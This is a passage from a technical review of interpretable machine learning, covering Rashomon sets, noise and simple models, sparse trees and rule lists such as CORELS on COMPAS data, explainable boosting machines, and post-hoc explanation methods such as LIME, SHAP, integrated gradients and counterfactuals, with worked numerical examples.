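A more realistic argument uses the distance between models. Suppose that every good complex model has a simple model within a distance δ of it, and that moving from one model to another changes the loss by at most *K* times the distance between them. Then the simple neighbour of *f̂* has a loss of at most L(*f̂*) + *K*δ, and it belongs to the Rashomon set if *K*δ is no larger than θ. A larger Rashomon set can hold more good models that are far apart, each with its own simple neighbour, so it contains more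 simple models.

The argument depends mainly on the assumption that simple models lie close to all the good complex ones, which is nearly what a sceptic would dispute. Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024) defend this assumption in *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, noting that trees can approximate almost any function and that a collection of boosted trees is equivalent to one deeper tree. But that deeper tree may be far too big to read, and whether a tree of depth five comes close enough depends on the dataset.

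Semenova and her co-authors trained five kinds of model, from logistic regression to random forests, on each of 38 public datasets. They then estimated the Rashomon ratio, the share of possible models that perform within a set margin of the best one, by sampling 250,000 trees of depth seven for each split of the data. They set the margin at five percentage points. Wherever the ratio was large, all five methods performed within about five points of each other. Where it was small, the methods performed similarly on some datasets but not on others. All five were accurate on a banknote dataset, but they differed widely on one that uses brain recordings to predict whether a person's eyes are open.

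Five points is a generous margin, about the same as the gap between logistic regression and the random forest in Breiman's hepatitis data, which Breiman considered important. The experiment still supports an easy check, which is to train several different kinds of model. If they all score about the same on new cases, a search for a simple one is probably worth the effort.

### Why noise favours simple models

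Rudin's group thinks large Rashomon sets are common because outcomes such as rearrest after prison are often noisy, meaning that the features do not fully determine them.

A little algebra shows what noise does. Take a model with error L and flip each outcome label at random with probability ρ, which is below one half. The model is now wrong if it used to be wrong and the label stayed the same, or if it used to be right and the label flipped. Its new error is

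L(1 − ρ) + (1 − L)ρ = ρ + (1 − 2ρ)L

Noise therefore multiplies the difference in error between any two models by 1 − 2ρ. Suppose a complex model has an error of 10% and a simple one 12%. After a quarter of the labels are flipped, their errors are 30% and 31%. With a margin of one percentage point, the noise brings the simple model into the Rashomon set. Semenova, Rudin and Parr prove that flipping labels in this way never shrinks the set defined by true error. The set may not grow either, since there may be no models just outside it.

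Boner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Using Noise to Infer Aspects of Simplicity Without Learning*, work out how much simplicity to expect. Suppose a developer picks the tree with the lowest sum of its error and a penalty λ for each leaf, a leaf being an end point where the tree gives its answer. On noisy labels the developer minimises

ρ + (1 − 2ρ)L + λ × leaves

Subtracting the constant ρ and dividing by 1 − 2ρ doesn't change which tree wins, so the result is the same as minimising

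L + λ/(1 − 2ρ) × leaves

on the cleaner labels. With λ = 0.01 and a quarter of the labels flipped, the penalty doubles to 0.02. A leaf that would correct 1.5% of the clean cases corrects only 0.75% of the noisy ones, so it no longer earns its place. The result covers any type of model and any measure of size, but it assumes that every label is equally likely to flip and it describes the average over many random flips.

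Noise also makes errors measured on a limited number of cases less stable, as Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023) describe in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*. On 1,000 cases, chance shifts the measured error by about 0.9 percentage points either way if the true error is 10%, and by about 1.4 if it is 30%. The estimation error of complex models therefore grows, and developers who notice the gap between their training and validation scores switch to simpler models. When Semenova and her colleagues added noise to real datasets, the tree depth selected by validation did fall. Across 19 datasets, they also found that simpler model classes contain a larger share of good models, because deepening the trees adds bad trees faster than good ones. They prove this for trees, assuming that correct cases clearly outnumber wrong ones in every leaf of every good tree and that some group of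 features is useless without the others. They acknowledge that the evidence linking noise to the size of the Rashomon set is mostly experimental.

The argument can fail when a complicated rule generates the labels without noise, because the Rashomon set can then be tiny and a simple model may perform badly. Rudin and colleagues apply this to copying an opaque model. The labels are then the opaque model's own outputs, which contain no noise, so simplifying the copy will generally make it less accurate. A small tree can therefore predict loan defaults as well as a neural network and still be a poor description of that network.

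Another limit, which the noise papers do not discuss, is that recording errors can hide a real difference in accuracy between models. Boner and colleagues count typing errors and subjective judgements as noise, along with real randomness. Suppose clerks have recorded a quarter of all diagnoses wrongly at random. A complex model that is wrong about 10% of patients and a simple one that is wrong about 12% will then have measured error rates of 30% and 31% on the test data. The simple model is two points worse, but the bad records hide half of the difference. Noise reduces the accuracy actually lost by choosing a simple model only when the outcome itself is uncertain. The 2023 paper cites estimates that between 8% and 38.5% of labels in real datasets are noisy, so a developer should find out which kind of noise the data contains.

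### Sparse trees and scoring systems

Knowing that a simple accurate model probably exists doesn't help much if nobody can find it. *Sparse* models are those with few parts, and Rudin's group builds sparse trees by searching for the one that minimises

error on the training data + λ × number of leaves

The penalty λ is the amount of accuracy the developer would give up to have one fewer leaf. With λ = 0.01, a new leaf must cut the error by at least one percentage point. A tree with four leaves and an error of 30% scores 0.30 + 0.04 = 0.34, which is lower, and so better, than the 0.35 scored by a tree with seven leaves and an error of 28%.

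CART picks whichever question helps most at each step, so it can perform badly when questions only help in combination. If patients are at risk when they take exactly one of two drugs, asking about either drug alone may reveal nothing about their risk, so CART may not start with either question. On one standard test problem, *Interpretable machine learning* shows that CART produced a tree with 16 leaves, while an optimal search produced one with nine.

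The search method in that comparison is GOSDT, which Lin, Zhong and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Generalized and Scalable Optimal Sparse Decision Trees*. Checking every tree would take far too long, so GOSDT rules out whole families of trees at once. It takes a partly built tree, counts the errors in the leaves it will not divide further, and assumes the rest of the tree will make no errors. Suppose the penalty is 0.01 per leaf and the best complete tree so far scores 0.34. If a partial tree has six leaves and its finished leaves already get 29% of all cases wrong, it can't score below 0.29 + 0.06 = 0.35, however it continues. GOSDT discards it and every tree that could grow from it. When nothing is left to check, the best tree found is provably optimal for the training data and the chosen penalty.

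This proof is useful for the debate as well as for the developer. If CART produces a small tree that performs poorly, the cause may be either CART or the limits of small trees. If the optimal small tree also performs poorly, the cause is the limits of small trees, and the developer can move on to another type of model.

Finding an optimal decision tree takes a lot of computing time. In 2021 the best searches could handle thousands of cases with tens of yes-or-no features within about ten minutes. Numerical features slow the search because each possible cut-off becomes a separate yes-or-no feature, so an age column with 80 different values becomes 79 features. *Near Optimal Decision Trees in a SPLIT Second* (2025) presents SPLIT, an algorithm that is faster but doesn't guarantee an exact optimum. On a bicycle-hire dataset, SPLIT took about 10 seconds and GOSDT took about 1,000, with similar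 penalised error on test data.

A *scoring system* adds up small whole numbers of points, and doctors have long written such systems by hand. Rudin gives a five-line example, produced by an algorithm called RiskSLIM, that predicts arrest within three years of release from prison. An age of 18 to 24 adds one point, an age of 40 or more subtracts one, and the other three lines add points for prior arrests. With no prior arrests, a 45-year-old scores −1, which means a predicted risk of 11.9%, a 30-year-old scores 0, which means 26.9%, and a 22-year-old scores 1, which means 50.0%. Anyone can check a prediction in their head and object to it. Rounding the weights of an ordinary logistic regression tends to give an inaccurate scoring system, so RiskSLIM searches for good whole numbers directly, which is again a hard computation.

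### COMPAS and a three-rule list

The example Rudin's group cites most often is a comparison between COMPAS and a very short *rule list*. Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, used records that ProPublica had collected on people in Broward County, Florida, who received a COMPAS score before trial in 2013 or 2014. After dropping incomplete records they had 6,907 people. The task was to predict who would face a new criminal charge within two years. Their algorithm, CORELS, searches for optimal rule lists in much the same way as GOSDT searches for trees. One of its lists reads:

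1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict a new charge.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict a new charge.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict a new charge.
4. Otherwise, predict no new charge.

Angelino and colleagues split the records into ten parts and tested CORELS on each part after training it on the other nine. The rule lists it found differed slightly between splits. They were right about 66.5% of the time on average, compared with 66.0% for COMPAS. The scores varied by almost two points between splits, so this difference is too small to separate them. The two also made similar kinds of error for black and for white defendants, and both wrongly predicted new charges more often for black defendants, who in these data were younger on average and had longer records. Because the rule list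 is readable, people can see that it uses only age, sex and prior offences, and can argue about whether that is fair.

The comparison is strong evidence that courts gain little accuracy from COMPAS's secrecy and 130 questions, but weaker evidence about opaque *learned* models. Rudin notes that experts designed COMPAS without any standard machine-learning algorithm, and that it would probably count as interpretable if the company published it. The rule lists also had an advantage, because CORELS trained on data from the same county and for the same outcome as the test. Angelino and colleagues also reduced the COMPAS scale from ten steps to two, counting scores of five and above as a prediction of a new charge, which discards some of its information.

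They also ran random forests and other learning algorithms on these records and found no statistically significant differences in accuracy. This comes closer to testing Rudin's view, although all the algorithms used the same 13 yes-or-no features, which left little for the complex ones to learn. Accuracy was also not very good, since every method, including the short list, was wrong about one person in three. Under the noise argument, simple and complex models should perform similarly on such a task.

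### Explainable boosting machines

Some problems need more detail than a handful of rules can hold. The *explainable boosting machine*, or EBM, is a fast version of the additive model that Caruana's team used for pneumonia. Nori, Jenkins and colleagues (2019) released it in *InterpretML*, a free software package from Microsoft. For a yes-or-no outcome its formula is

log-odds = β₀ + Σ f_j(x_j) + Σ f_ij(x_i, x_j)

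The log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio of the probability that the event happens to the probability that it doesn't. β₀ is a constant. Each f_j is a curve for one feature, which can take any shape, and each f_ij is a surface for a pair of features, which the software draws as a heat map.

Training starts with flat curves. The algorithm takes one feature, say age, and fits a very small decision tree that uses age alone to predict the model's remaining errors. It adds a small fraction of that tree to the age curve, then does the same for each of the other features in turn before starting another round. The fraction is small so that the order of the features hardly matters. After thousands of rounds there are thousands of age trees, which add up to a single curve because each depends only on age. The algorithm also repeats the whole process on random samples of the data and averages the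 results to make the curves smoother. This method comes from *Intelligible Models for Classification and Regression* (2012), which compared many ways of fitting additive models and found this combination the best on datasets with a small or moderate number of features.

An EBM adds pairs of features after it has fitted the single-feature curves. A model with 46 features has 1,035 possible pairs, too many to fit fully or to read, so the EBM filters them with a method called FAST. *Interpretable Machine Learning based on Functional ANOVA Framework* (2023) explains that FAST fits a rough model of each pair to the remaining errors and ranks the pairs by how much they reduce those errors. The EBM keeps only the top few pairs and fits them fully in a second stage of boosting. *Explainable Boosting Machines with Sparsity* (Greenwell, Dahlmann and Dhoble, 2023) describes a version that keeps ten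 by default.

To make a prediction, the software looks up each term and adds. Take an invented patient in a pneumonia model. The constant is −2.0, age contributes +0.8, a blood test +0.5 and asthma −0.3:

log-odds = −2.0 + 0.8 + 0.5 − 0.3 = −1.0

risk = 1 / (1 + *e*^1.0) ≈ 27%

These contributions are the calculation itself, so they are necessarily faithful to the model. A doctor who distrusts the asthma term can delete it, which changes the log-odds to −0.7 and raises the risk to 33%. The same edit applies to every patient with asthma, but its effect in percentage points varies. For someone with log-odds of −4.0, deleting the term raises the risk only from 1.8% to 2.4%. Deleting the term leaves any pairwise heat maps that involve asthma in place, so the doctor has to check those too.

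### Models that are readable only in name

Critics can fairly question whether anyone reads such a model in full. An EBM has at least one term for every feature, so a dataset with 300 features gives at least 300 graphs. Rudin herself writes that people can handle only about seven things at once, and she prefers sparse models because they show how the variables work together. By that standard, the pneumonia model, with 56 terms, is already a compromise. Rudin and colleagues recommend additive models with pairwise terms only when a dataset needs a more complex model than a sparse one.

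Greenwell and colleagues propose a remedy and test it on records of 1,822 patients with ALS, a progressive nerve disease. Their EBM used 369 features to predict how fast the disease would advance, and had 379 terms. They multiplied each term by a weight and chose the weights to minimise the error plus a penalty on the sum of the weights. This penalty, known as the LASSO, sets many weights to exactly zero. Only 19 terms remained, and the error on the test data hardly rose. This result is slightly optimistic, because they used the same test data to choose the strength of the penalty.

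The 19 surviving terms are also harder to read than 19 single-variable terms would be. Ten of them are pairs, and all ten involve Onset.Delta, a variable that concerns the timing of the disease's onset. The model no longer has a separate curve for this variable, so anybody who wants to know what it has learned about onset must combine ten heat maps. Charran (2023), in *Cross Feature Selection to Eliminate Spurious Interactions and Single Feature Dominance*, describes the dominance of one variable across pairs as a known weakness of EBMs, along with spurious pairs that involve redundant features.

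Correlated features cause a subtler problem. Suppose two blood tests almost always give the same reading, and a high reading should add 0.8 to the log-odds. The model can give 0.4 to each test, or 0.8 to one and nothing to the other, or +1.5 to one and −0.7 to the other. The predictions on the available data are nearly identical, but the graphs differ, and in the last case a harmful sign looks protective. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) says that training on one feature at a time effectively reduces this problem. Such training does tend to split the effect between the tests, which avoids the strangest solutions, but it can't determine which test matters, because the data do not contain the answer. If the effect is split evenly and a doctor deletes one curve as suspect, half of the effect remains in the other.

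These objections show that people can read a model without understanding it. *Value-oriented policy distillation for interpretable wind farm power control* (2026), which uses EBMs to control wind turbines, warns that experts may be unable to justify a transparent model's explanations from their knowledge of the field. Finding a graph that no expert can justify is still useful to someone deciding whether to release the model. A developer with 379 graphs can at least sort them by their average effect on predictions and start with the largest. The main danger is that people will treat the graphs as facts about the disease, when they only describe the model.

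### Choosing among many good models

In recent years Rudin's group has moved from finding one good model to finding all of them. The TreeFARMS algorithm lists every sparse tree in the Rashomon set, and a companion tool lets people browse them. For the COMPAS data, the tool displayed 1,365 trees. Rudin centred her keynote on this idea at a 2026 conference of INFORMS, a professional society for operations research. According to INFORMS's *Amazing Things Come from Having Many Good Models* (2026), she argued that algorithms should return all the sufficiently good models so that users can choose one that fits their knowledge of the field, instead of changing settings and retraining each time they dislike the result.

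This would help a lot with quirks that don't affect accuracy, but less with a fault like the asthma pattern, which makes the model *more* accurate on the recorded patients. A model without that pattern might fall outside the set if the margin is small.

When many models perform well, there is also a limit to what a developer can learn from one of them. Rudin and colleagues scrambled one variable, an external estimate of risk, in a loan dataset from the credit-scoring company FICO. This raised the loss of a boosted-tree model by 18%, but raised the loss of an equally accurate interpretable model by only 1%. A developer who read the interpretable model would have learned almost nothing about what the boosted trees relied on, which is a reason to release the same model that the developer has read.

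Rudin and colleagues want interpretable models to be the default for many high-stakes decisions. They make exceptions where nobody needs a reason, where there is no practical way to build an interpretable model, or where a model is 100% accurate, and they suggest lesion detection in medical images as an example of the last. The exception for perfect accuracy is hard to reconcile with Rudin's earlier paper, because a model can get a perfect test score while relying on a spurious cue. That paper describes a neural network for X-ray images that had picked up on the word "portable", which appears in the image and indicates the type of machine.

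The keynote's medical example, also from imaging, was an opaque model that could predict breast cancer years ahead from mammograms, but with no explanation of its predictions. Rudin's team had to explain this model before they knew which feature a simpler one should use. They found that it relied heavily on differences between the left and right breast, which doctors had not recognised as a warning sign. They then built a much simpler model around this asymmetry, and it performed nearly as well.

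## The view that accurate models can be explained from their inputs and outputs

Many researchers advise developers to train the most accurate model they can, whatever its form, and then use a separate method to work out how its outputs depend on its inputs. Like DARPA's model induction, this approach leaves the trained model's accuracy unchanged. Rudin's team needed an explanation of the opaque mammogram model before they could build a simpler one, but these researchers would have kept the opaque model and its explanation.

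In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) argued for this view as a way to help developers decide whether to release a model. They mention a medical dataset in which the patient's ID number was strongly correlated with the diagnosis in both the training and validation data. A model that used the ID would score well and then fail on new patients. The fault would be very hard to see in the raw data, but the ID would appear in any list of the features behind a prediction. They also value methods that work on every type of model, because a developer can then compare a neural network with a random forest in the same way. A developer might reject the more accurate of two article recommenders after learning that it favours clickbait.

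An accurate opaque model may also describe the data better than a simple one. In *Explainable AI for Trees*, Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019) simulated a health outcome that depended only on age and body mass index. When they made the effect of body mass index moderately curved, a linear model gave weight to irrelevant features, even where it was still as accurate as a large collection of boosted trees. This supports Breiman's advice to look for accuracy first. But additive models are interpretable and can also fit curves, so the result is evidence against linear models, not against interpretable models in general.

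### Describing the whole model at once

A *partial dependence plot* shows how a model's average prediction changes with one feature. To draw one for age, the developer sets the age in every test record to 30, leaves the other entries alone and averages the model's predictions, then does the same for 40, 50 and so on. For *n* records and a chosen value *v*,

PD(*v*) = (1/*n*) Σᵢ *f*(*v*, other features of record *i*)

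An expert can compare the resulting curve with what they know about the field. But the curve is an average, so it can hide opposite effects. If a drug raises the predicted risk by ten points for half of the patients and lowers it by ten points for the other half, the curve is flat. Drawing a separate line for each record shows both effects. Setting everyone's age to 30 also creates records that could never exist, such as a 30-year-old who retired 20 years ago. The model's predictions for these records may mean little.

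A *global surrogate* is a readable model, usually a small decision tree, that imitates the opaque one. The developer runs the opaque model on many records and trains the tree to predict its outputs instead of the true outcomes. The tree gives approximate rules for the whole model, and the developer checks them by measuring agreement on new records:

agreement = records on which the tree and the model give the same prediction / all records

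A decision tree can agree closely with the model it imitates even when both are wrong about the patients. Overall agreement can also be high when the tree imitates rare predictions poorly. Suppose a model predicts death for 100 of 1,000 patients. A tree that matches 890 of the 900 predicted survivals and 50 of the 100 predicted deaths agrees with the model 94% of the time, but it misses half of the predicted deaths, which matter most. A deeper tree would agree more often but be harder to read. The developer can therefore keep the accurate model, but still has to trade the tree's readability against its faithfulness to that model.

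### LIME

Ribeiro and colleagues' method, *LIME* (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), fits a simple model that only needs to match the original near one case rather than everywhere. This simple model shows which parts of that input mattered for the prediction.

To explain how a model classified an email, LIME deletes random words from the email to make thousands of altered copies and runs the model on each. It gives more weight to copies closer to the original. It then fits a linear formula that predicts the model's output from the presence or absence of a few words, such as ten. The weights in that formula are the explanation. For images, LIME greys out patches of similar pixels instead of deleting words.

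In symbols, the explanation of a case *x* is the simple model *g* that minimises

L(*f*, *g*, πₓ) + Ω(*g*)

where L(*f*, *g*, πₓ) = Σ πₓ(*z*) × (*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z′*))²

and πₓ(*z*) = exp(−D(*x*, *z*)² / σ²)

*f* is the opaque model, *z* is an altered copy, and *z′* is a list of ones and zeros recording which words the copy still contains. D is a measure of distance, and σ sets how quickly the weight falls as copies get further from the original. Ω(*g*) penalises complexity. In this version it is zero if *g* uses no more than the permitted number of words and infinite otherwise. Finding the exact minimum is too slow, so LIME first selects the words with the LASSO and then fits their weights by least squares. The LASSO is the same penalty that Greenwell and colleagues used to remove terms from their additive model.

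Ribeiro and colleagues tried LIME on a model that labelled messages from online discussion groups as Christian or atheist. The model classified 94% of held-out messages correctly. For one message, LIME gave large weights to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were atheist. Developers want to find such spurious cues before release.

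LIME can only assign weights to the parts of the input that the developer has chosen. If a model labels every sepia photograph "retro", no single patch is responsible, so greying out patches will not reveal the rule. A linear formula may also fit badly when the model's behaviour changes sharply near the case being explained. The developer can measure the fit on the altered copies and report it with the explanation.

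### Shapley values

A LIME explanation depends on the choice of σ and of the distance measure, and no choice of either is correct in general. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) proposed replacing such choices with a rule from game theory. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley had worked out this rule in 1953 to divide a team's earnings fairly among its members. Their method, SHAP (Shapley additive explanations), treats the features as the team and the prediction as its earnings.

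Take a model with two features, each equal to 0 or 1:

*f* = 10 + 20A + 10B + 10AB

Changing both features from 0 to 1 raises the output from 10 to 50. Each feature's share of this increase of 40 depends on which one changes first, because the last term is nonzero only when both are 1. Shapley's rule averages each feature's share over all possible orders.

| Order | Credit to A | Credit to B |
|---|---|---|
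| A moves first | 30 − 10 = 20 | 50 − 30 = 20 |
| B moves first | 50 − 20 = 30 | 20 − 10 = 10 |
| Average | 25 | 15 |

The credits of 25 and 15 add up to 40. Each feature's credit is the whole effect of its own term plus half the effect of the shared term.

For *M* features, the credit for feature *i* is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of the other features, |S| is the number of features in S, and v(S) is the model's output when only the features in S are present. The first bracket is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly the features in S come before *i*. For A in the example, S is either empty or contains only B. Each set has a weight of one half, which gives ½ × 20 + ½ × 30 = 25.

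Shapley proved that this is the only rule with four properties: the credits add up to the total change, features that always have the same effect get equal credit, a feature that never changes the output gets none, and the credits for a sum of two models are the sums of their separate credits. LIME does not guarantee that its credits add up to the total change. Suppose it explains the case A = B = 1 and halves a copy's weight for each feature that moves back to 0. The best-fitting line is about 5.6 + 26.7A + 16.7B, so the two coefficients add up to 43.3 instead of 40. Lundberg and Lee found the weighting under which LIME's regression gives exactly the Shapley values. Their *Kernel SHAP* uses this weighting on a sample of feature sets and needs only black-box access.

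### Choosing what to compare with

In the example, a feature that is "absent" has the value 0. Real models rarely accept an input with missing entries, so the developer has to fill the gaps from a *baseline*, and the credits depend on which baseline they choose. If the example's baseline had been A = 1 and B = 0, A would get no credit and B would get 20. Both answers are correct, but they compare the model's output with its output at different baselines.

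Common baselines include all zeros, the average of the data, a sample of real records and, for pictures, a blurred version of the image. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) asks researchers to report their baseline with every explanation, because no attribution method is free of such assumptions. Zero is often a poor choice, since a blood pressure of zero does not describe a healthy patient. An average works better for linear models. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) points out that, with this baseline, a person of average height and weight gets no credit for either. For other models, the average can describe an impossible person, such as a patient who is 4% pregnant. Computing the credits against many real records and averaging them avoids this problem. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) proves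 that the result is the *interventional* Shapley value, for which the model's output is averaged over replacement values drawn from the reference records.

Interventional values still rely on mixed records that may be unrealistic. *Conditional* Shapley values fill in missing features only with values that are plausible given the features present, but they can give credit to features the model ignores. Suppose a model computes 10 × A, half of all people have A = 1 and the rest have A = 0, and a second feature C always equals A. The average prediction is 5. For someone with A = C = 1, the prediction is 10, and the interventional method attributes the entire difference of 5 to A. The conditional method attributes 2.5 to each feature, because knowing C reveals A. Conditional values are therefore unsuitable for an auditor who wants to know whether a model uses race, as race may get credit merely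 for being correlated with something the model does use.

*The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) concludes that the proof of uniqueness means little in practice, since different ways of applying the formula give very different results. This is a fair criticism of anyone who presents Shapley values as the only correct explanation. It applies less to a developer with a specific question, because the question usually determines the baseline.

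Exact Shapley values can take a lot of computation because each feature can be present or absent, so *M* features form 2^*M* sets. Fourteen features make 16,384 sets, and the 46 features in the pneumonia data make about 70 trillion. For tree models, Lundberg and colleagues' *TreeExplainer* avoids listing the sets by passing through each tree and tracking the share of them that would reach each leaf. It computes exact values for large forests in a practical time, but it needs access to the trees themselves.

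### Gradients

For a neural network with thousands of pixels as inputs, a faster option is the *gradient*, which measures how quickly the output changes when one input changes slightly. Software can compute the gradient for every pixel in a single backward pass through the network. An image of these gradients is called a *saliency map*. The calculation needs white-box access, but the gradients describe only how outputs respond to inputs. Two networks that give the same output for every input have the same gradients, however different they are inside.

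Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, show how gradients can miss an important feature. Suppose the output equals *x* until *x* reaches 1 and then stays at 1. At *x* = 2 the gradient is zero, because a small change in *x* does not affect the output. But the output is 1 only because of *x*, since it would be 0 at *x* = 0. Similarly, when a detector's score is already near its maximum, a gradient-based saliency map can be nearly blank where the evidence is strongest.

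Their solution, *integrated gradients*, adds up gradients along a straight path from a baseline *x′* to the input *x*:

IGᵢ(*x*) = (*x*ᵢ − *x′*ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [ ∂F(*x′* + α(*x* − *x′*)) / ∂*x*ᵢ ] dα

Here F is the network's output, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. In the flat example, the gradient is 1 along the first half of the path and 0 along the second. Its average is one half, and multiplying by the distance of 2 gives a credit of 1, which is the whole change in the output. In general,

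Σᵢ IGᵢ(*x*) = F(*x*) − F(*x′*)

This property is called *completeness*, and developers can use it to check the calculation. In practice, the software approximates the integral with a sum over 20 to 300 points. If the credits do not add up to roughly the change in output, the sum needs more points.

For *f* = 10 + 20A + 10B + 10AB, integrated gradients give the same 25 and 15 as Shapley's rule, but the two methods can give different answers for other functions. Suppose the output is the smaller of two inputs, and the first rises from 0 to 1 while the second rises from 0 to 3. Integrated gradients give all the credit to the first input because it is always the smaller one along the straight path, while Shapley's rule gives each input half. Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between them somewhat subjective. Later researchers have also tried curved paths, which, according to *Using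 the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025), keep completeness but may treat interchangeable inputs unequally.

The usual baseline for images is a black picture. Black pixels then get no credit, because *x*ᵢ − *x′*ᵢ is zero. A developer whose network detects dark patches should therefore also try another baseline. For text, Sundararajan and colleagues use a baseline in which the numbers representing each word are all zero.

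In one of their examples, a model that sorted questions by the type of answer they needed had learned to treat the name "charles" as a sign of a yes-or-no question. In another, involving a chemistry network, atoms bonded to different neighbours received identical credits, which made no sense. The team investigated and found that the network's design did not fully combine its information about atoms with its information about pairs of atoms.

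### Counterfactual explanations

A *counterfactual explanation* describes a small change to a case that would have changed the model's output. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, give the example of a bank that refuses a loan to someone earning £30,000 and tells them they would have received it with an income of £45,000. They designed the method mainly for people affected by decisions, who may want to contest them or get a better result next time. A developer can also use it to find out what a decision depends on.

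The computer searches for an altered case *x′* that gives the desired output *y′* while staying close to the original case *x*. It minimises

λ(*f*(*x′*) − *y′*)² + d(*x*, *x′*)

and increases λ until the output is close enough to *y′*. The distance is

d(*x*, *x′*) = Σₖ |*x*ₖ − *x′*ₖ| / MADₖ

where MADₖ, the median absolute deviation, measures how much feature *k* typically varies. Dividing by it makes a change of £5,000 comparable with a change of five years. Adding up absolute differences, instead of squaring them, favours explanations that change only a few features.

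Wachter and colleagues tested the search on a small neural network that predicted first-year law school grades from race, earlier grades and an entrance exam score. They looked for changes to the inputs that would have given each of five students an average prediction. For the three white students, changing the exam score was enough. For the two black students, the search changed both the exam score and their race, to white, so their predictions depended on race.

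The distance measure had a large effect. With plain squared distances, the search produced impossible grade averages such as −1.6, because grades vary over a much smaller range than exam scores. It also gave race fractional values until the team restricted race to 0 or 1. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2019) notes that the scales of different features rarely correspond in a meaningful way. The formula above also needs adjusting for yes-or-no features, whose median absolute deviation is zero unless the two answers are equally common. For these features, the developer has to set the distance between the two answers, such as "asthma" and "no asthma".

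A counterfactual that changes race shows that race affects the prediction. If the counterfactual leaves race unchanged, the model may still use race, because the search may have found a smaller change to other inputs that also alters the prediction. Wachter and colleagues think that large statistical analyses are better than explanations of single decisions for finding systematic bias.

### From single cases to the whole model

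A developer deciding on a release needs an account of the model's overall behaviour, and one explained prediction is only a sample of it. Reading thousands of explanations is impractical, so Ribeiro and colleagues wrote a procedure called *SP-LIME* to choose a few that cover the most ground. It places all the explanations in a table W with one row per case and one column per feature. For text, it scores the importance of feature *j* as

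Iⱼ = √( Σᵢ |Wᵢⱼ| )

It then picks the case whose explanation covers the most total importance, and keeps adding the case that covers the most remaining importance until it has as many cases as the developer is willing to read. This step-by-step selection always covers at least 63% of the importance that the best possible selection would cover.

Shapley values are convenient to combine because they share the units of the model's output. The simplest summary of a feature is the average size of its Shapley values, ignoring sign, but this can hide rare effects. A feature that adds 3 to the score of one patient in a hundred has the same average, 0.03, as a feature that adds 0.03 to everyone's score. Lundberg and colleagues therefore plot every person as a dot, with one row of dots per feature, so that the rare patients appear far to one side. Using these plots on a model of death risk trained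 on 14,407 Americans, they found that many medical measurements had little overall importance but greatly raised the predicted risk of a few people.

Plotting a feature's credit against its value produces a graph that resembles a partial dependence plot but also shows the individual cases. In the same model, a blood pressure of 180 raised the predicted risk more for younger people than for older ones. Lundberg and colleagues also calculated credits for pairs of features, which separate an interaction like this one from the effect of blood pressure alone. Another of their methods groups people by the reasons for their predicted risk, so that a developer can check each group against medical knowledge.

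These summaries partly address the pneumonia team's worry about what else its networks had learned. Every feature gets a row, so a developer does not have to suspect asthma in advance. If asthma lowers the predicted risk, the asthmatics' dots lie on the lower-risk side, where they should not be. Effects that involve three or more features at once may still not appear in either the single-feature plots or the pairs.

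A developer can also divide the model's *error*, rather than its prediction, among the features. Lundberg and colleagues trained a model on one year of hospital records to predict how long procedures would take, then ran it on the next three years of records. They deliberately swapped the labels of two operating rooms partway through. The swap was not visible in the overall error, but a plot of the error attributed to one of the rooms showed clearly when it began. Another plot led them to a real, temporary fault in the hospital's records that nobody had noticed. A developer who holds back recent data can run the same test before release.

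### The cost in computation

Explanations take computing time, and the amount varies greatly between methods.

| Method | Access | Main computing cost |
|---|---|---|
| Partial dependence | Black-box | One prediction per record for each value tried |
| Surrogate tree | Black-box | One prediction per record, then training the tree |
| LIME | Black-box | Thousands of predictions per case |
| Exact Shapley values, any model | Black-box | 2^*M* feature sets per case |
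| Integrated gradients | White-box | Usually 20 to 300 gradient calculations per case |
| Counterfactuals | Black-box, but faster with gradients | One search per case, usually repeated from several starting points |

Slow methods limit how many cases a developer can explain, even before release. In 2016, LIME took less than three seconds on a laptop to explain one prediction of a random forest with 1,000 trees, but about ten minutes to explain a large neural network's prediction for one image. At that speed, explaining 10,000 test images in sequence would take about 69 days. Lundberg and colleagues estimated that general-purpose methods would need almost two days of processor time for basic explanations of their kidney-disease data and more than three years for pairs of features.

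The best-known *tabular foundation model*, TabPFN, is a large neural network that its developers trained on more than 100 million artificial tables. Given a new table, it uses the rows with known outcomes as context and predicts the outcomes of the other rows without further training. Its predictions are often excellent, but running it thousands of times per explanation is slow. Sena and Azevedo (2026), in *Real-Time Explanations for Tabular Foundation Models*, built ShapPFN, a small model of this kind that produces a credit for every feature along with each prediction. Its output is a base value plus the credits, and its training penalises credits that do not match the model's behaviour when features are missing. Explaining 50 cases took 0.06 seconds on average, against 610 seconds with Kernel SHAP, and the two sets of credits agreed closely on the 14 datasets compared, all with few features.

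ShapPFN's average AUC was 0.848, the same as that of a similar model without explanations. The full TabPFN reached 0.872, but it differs from ShapPFN in other ways too, so the gap does not measure how much the explanations reduce performance. ShapPFN adds up its credits as an additive model does, but it is less readable because each credit depends on all the other features. No single graph can therefore show how the model uses age, for example.

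Olsen and Christensen (2026), in *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models*, used TabPFN to explain other models. Conditional Shapley values require an estimate of the model's average output for every set of known features, which normally means training a separate predictor for each set. TabPFN can make all of these estimates without retraining. On a dataset with 14 features, it took about three days, compared with 35 for an earlier method, but its estimates were slightly less accurate than the best tree-based ones. Part of the speed-up comes from the hardware, because the new runs used a graphics processor and the old ones used an ordinary processor.
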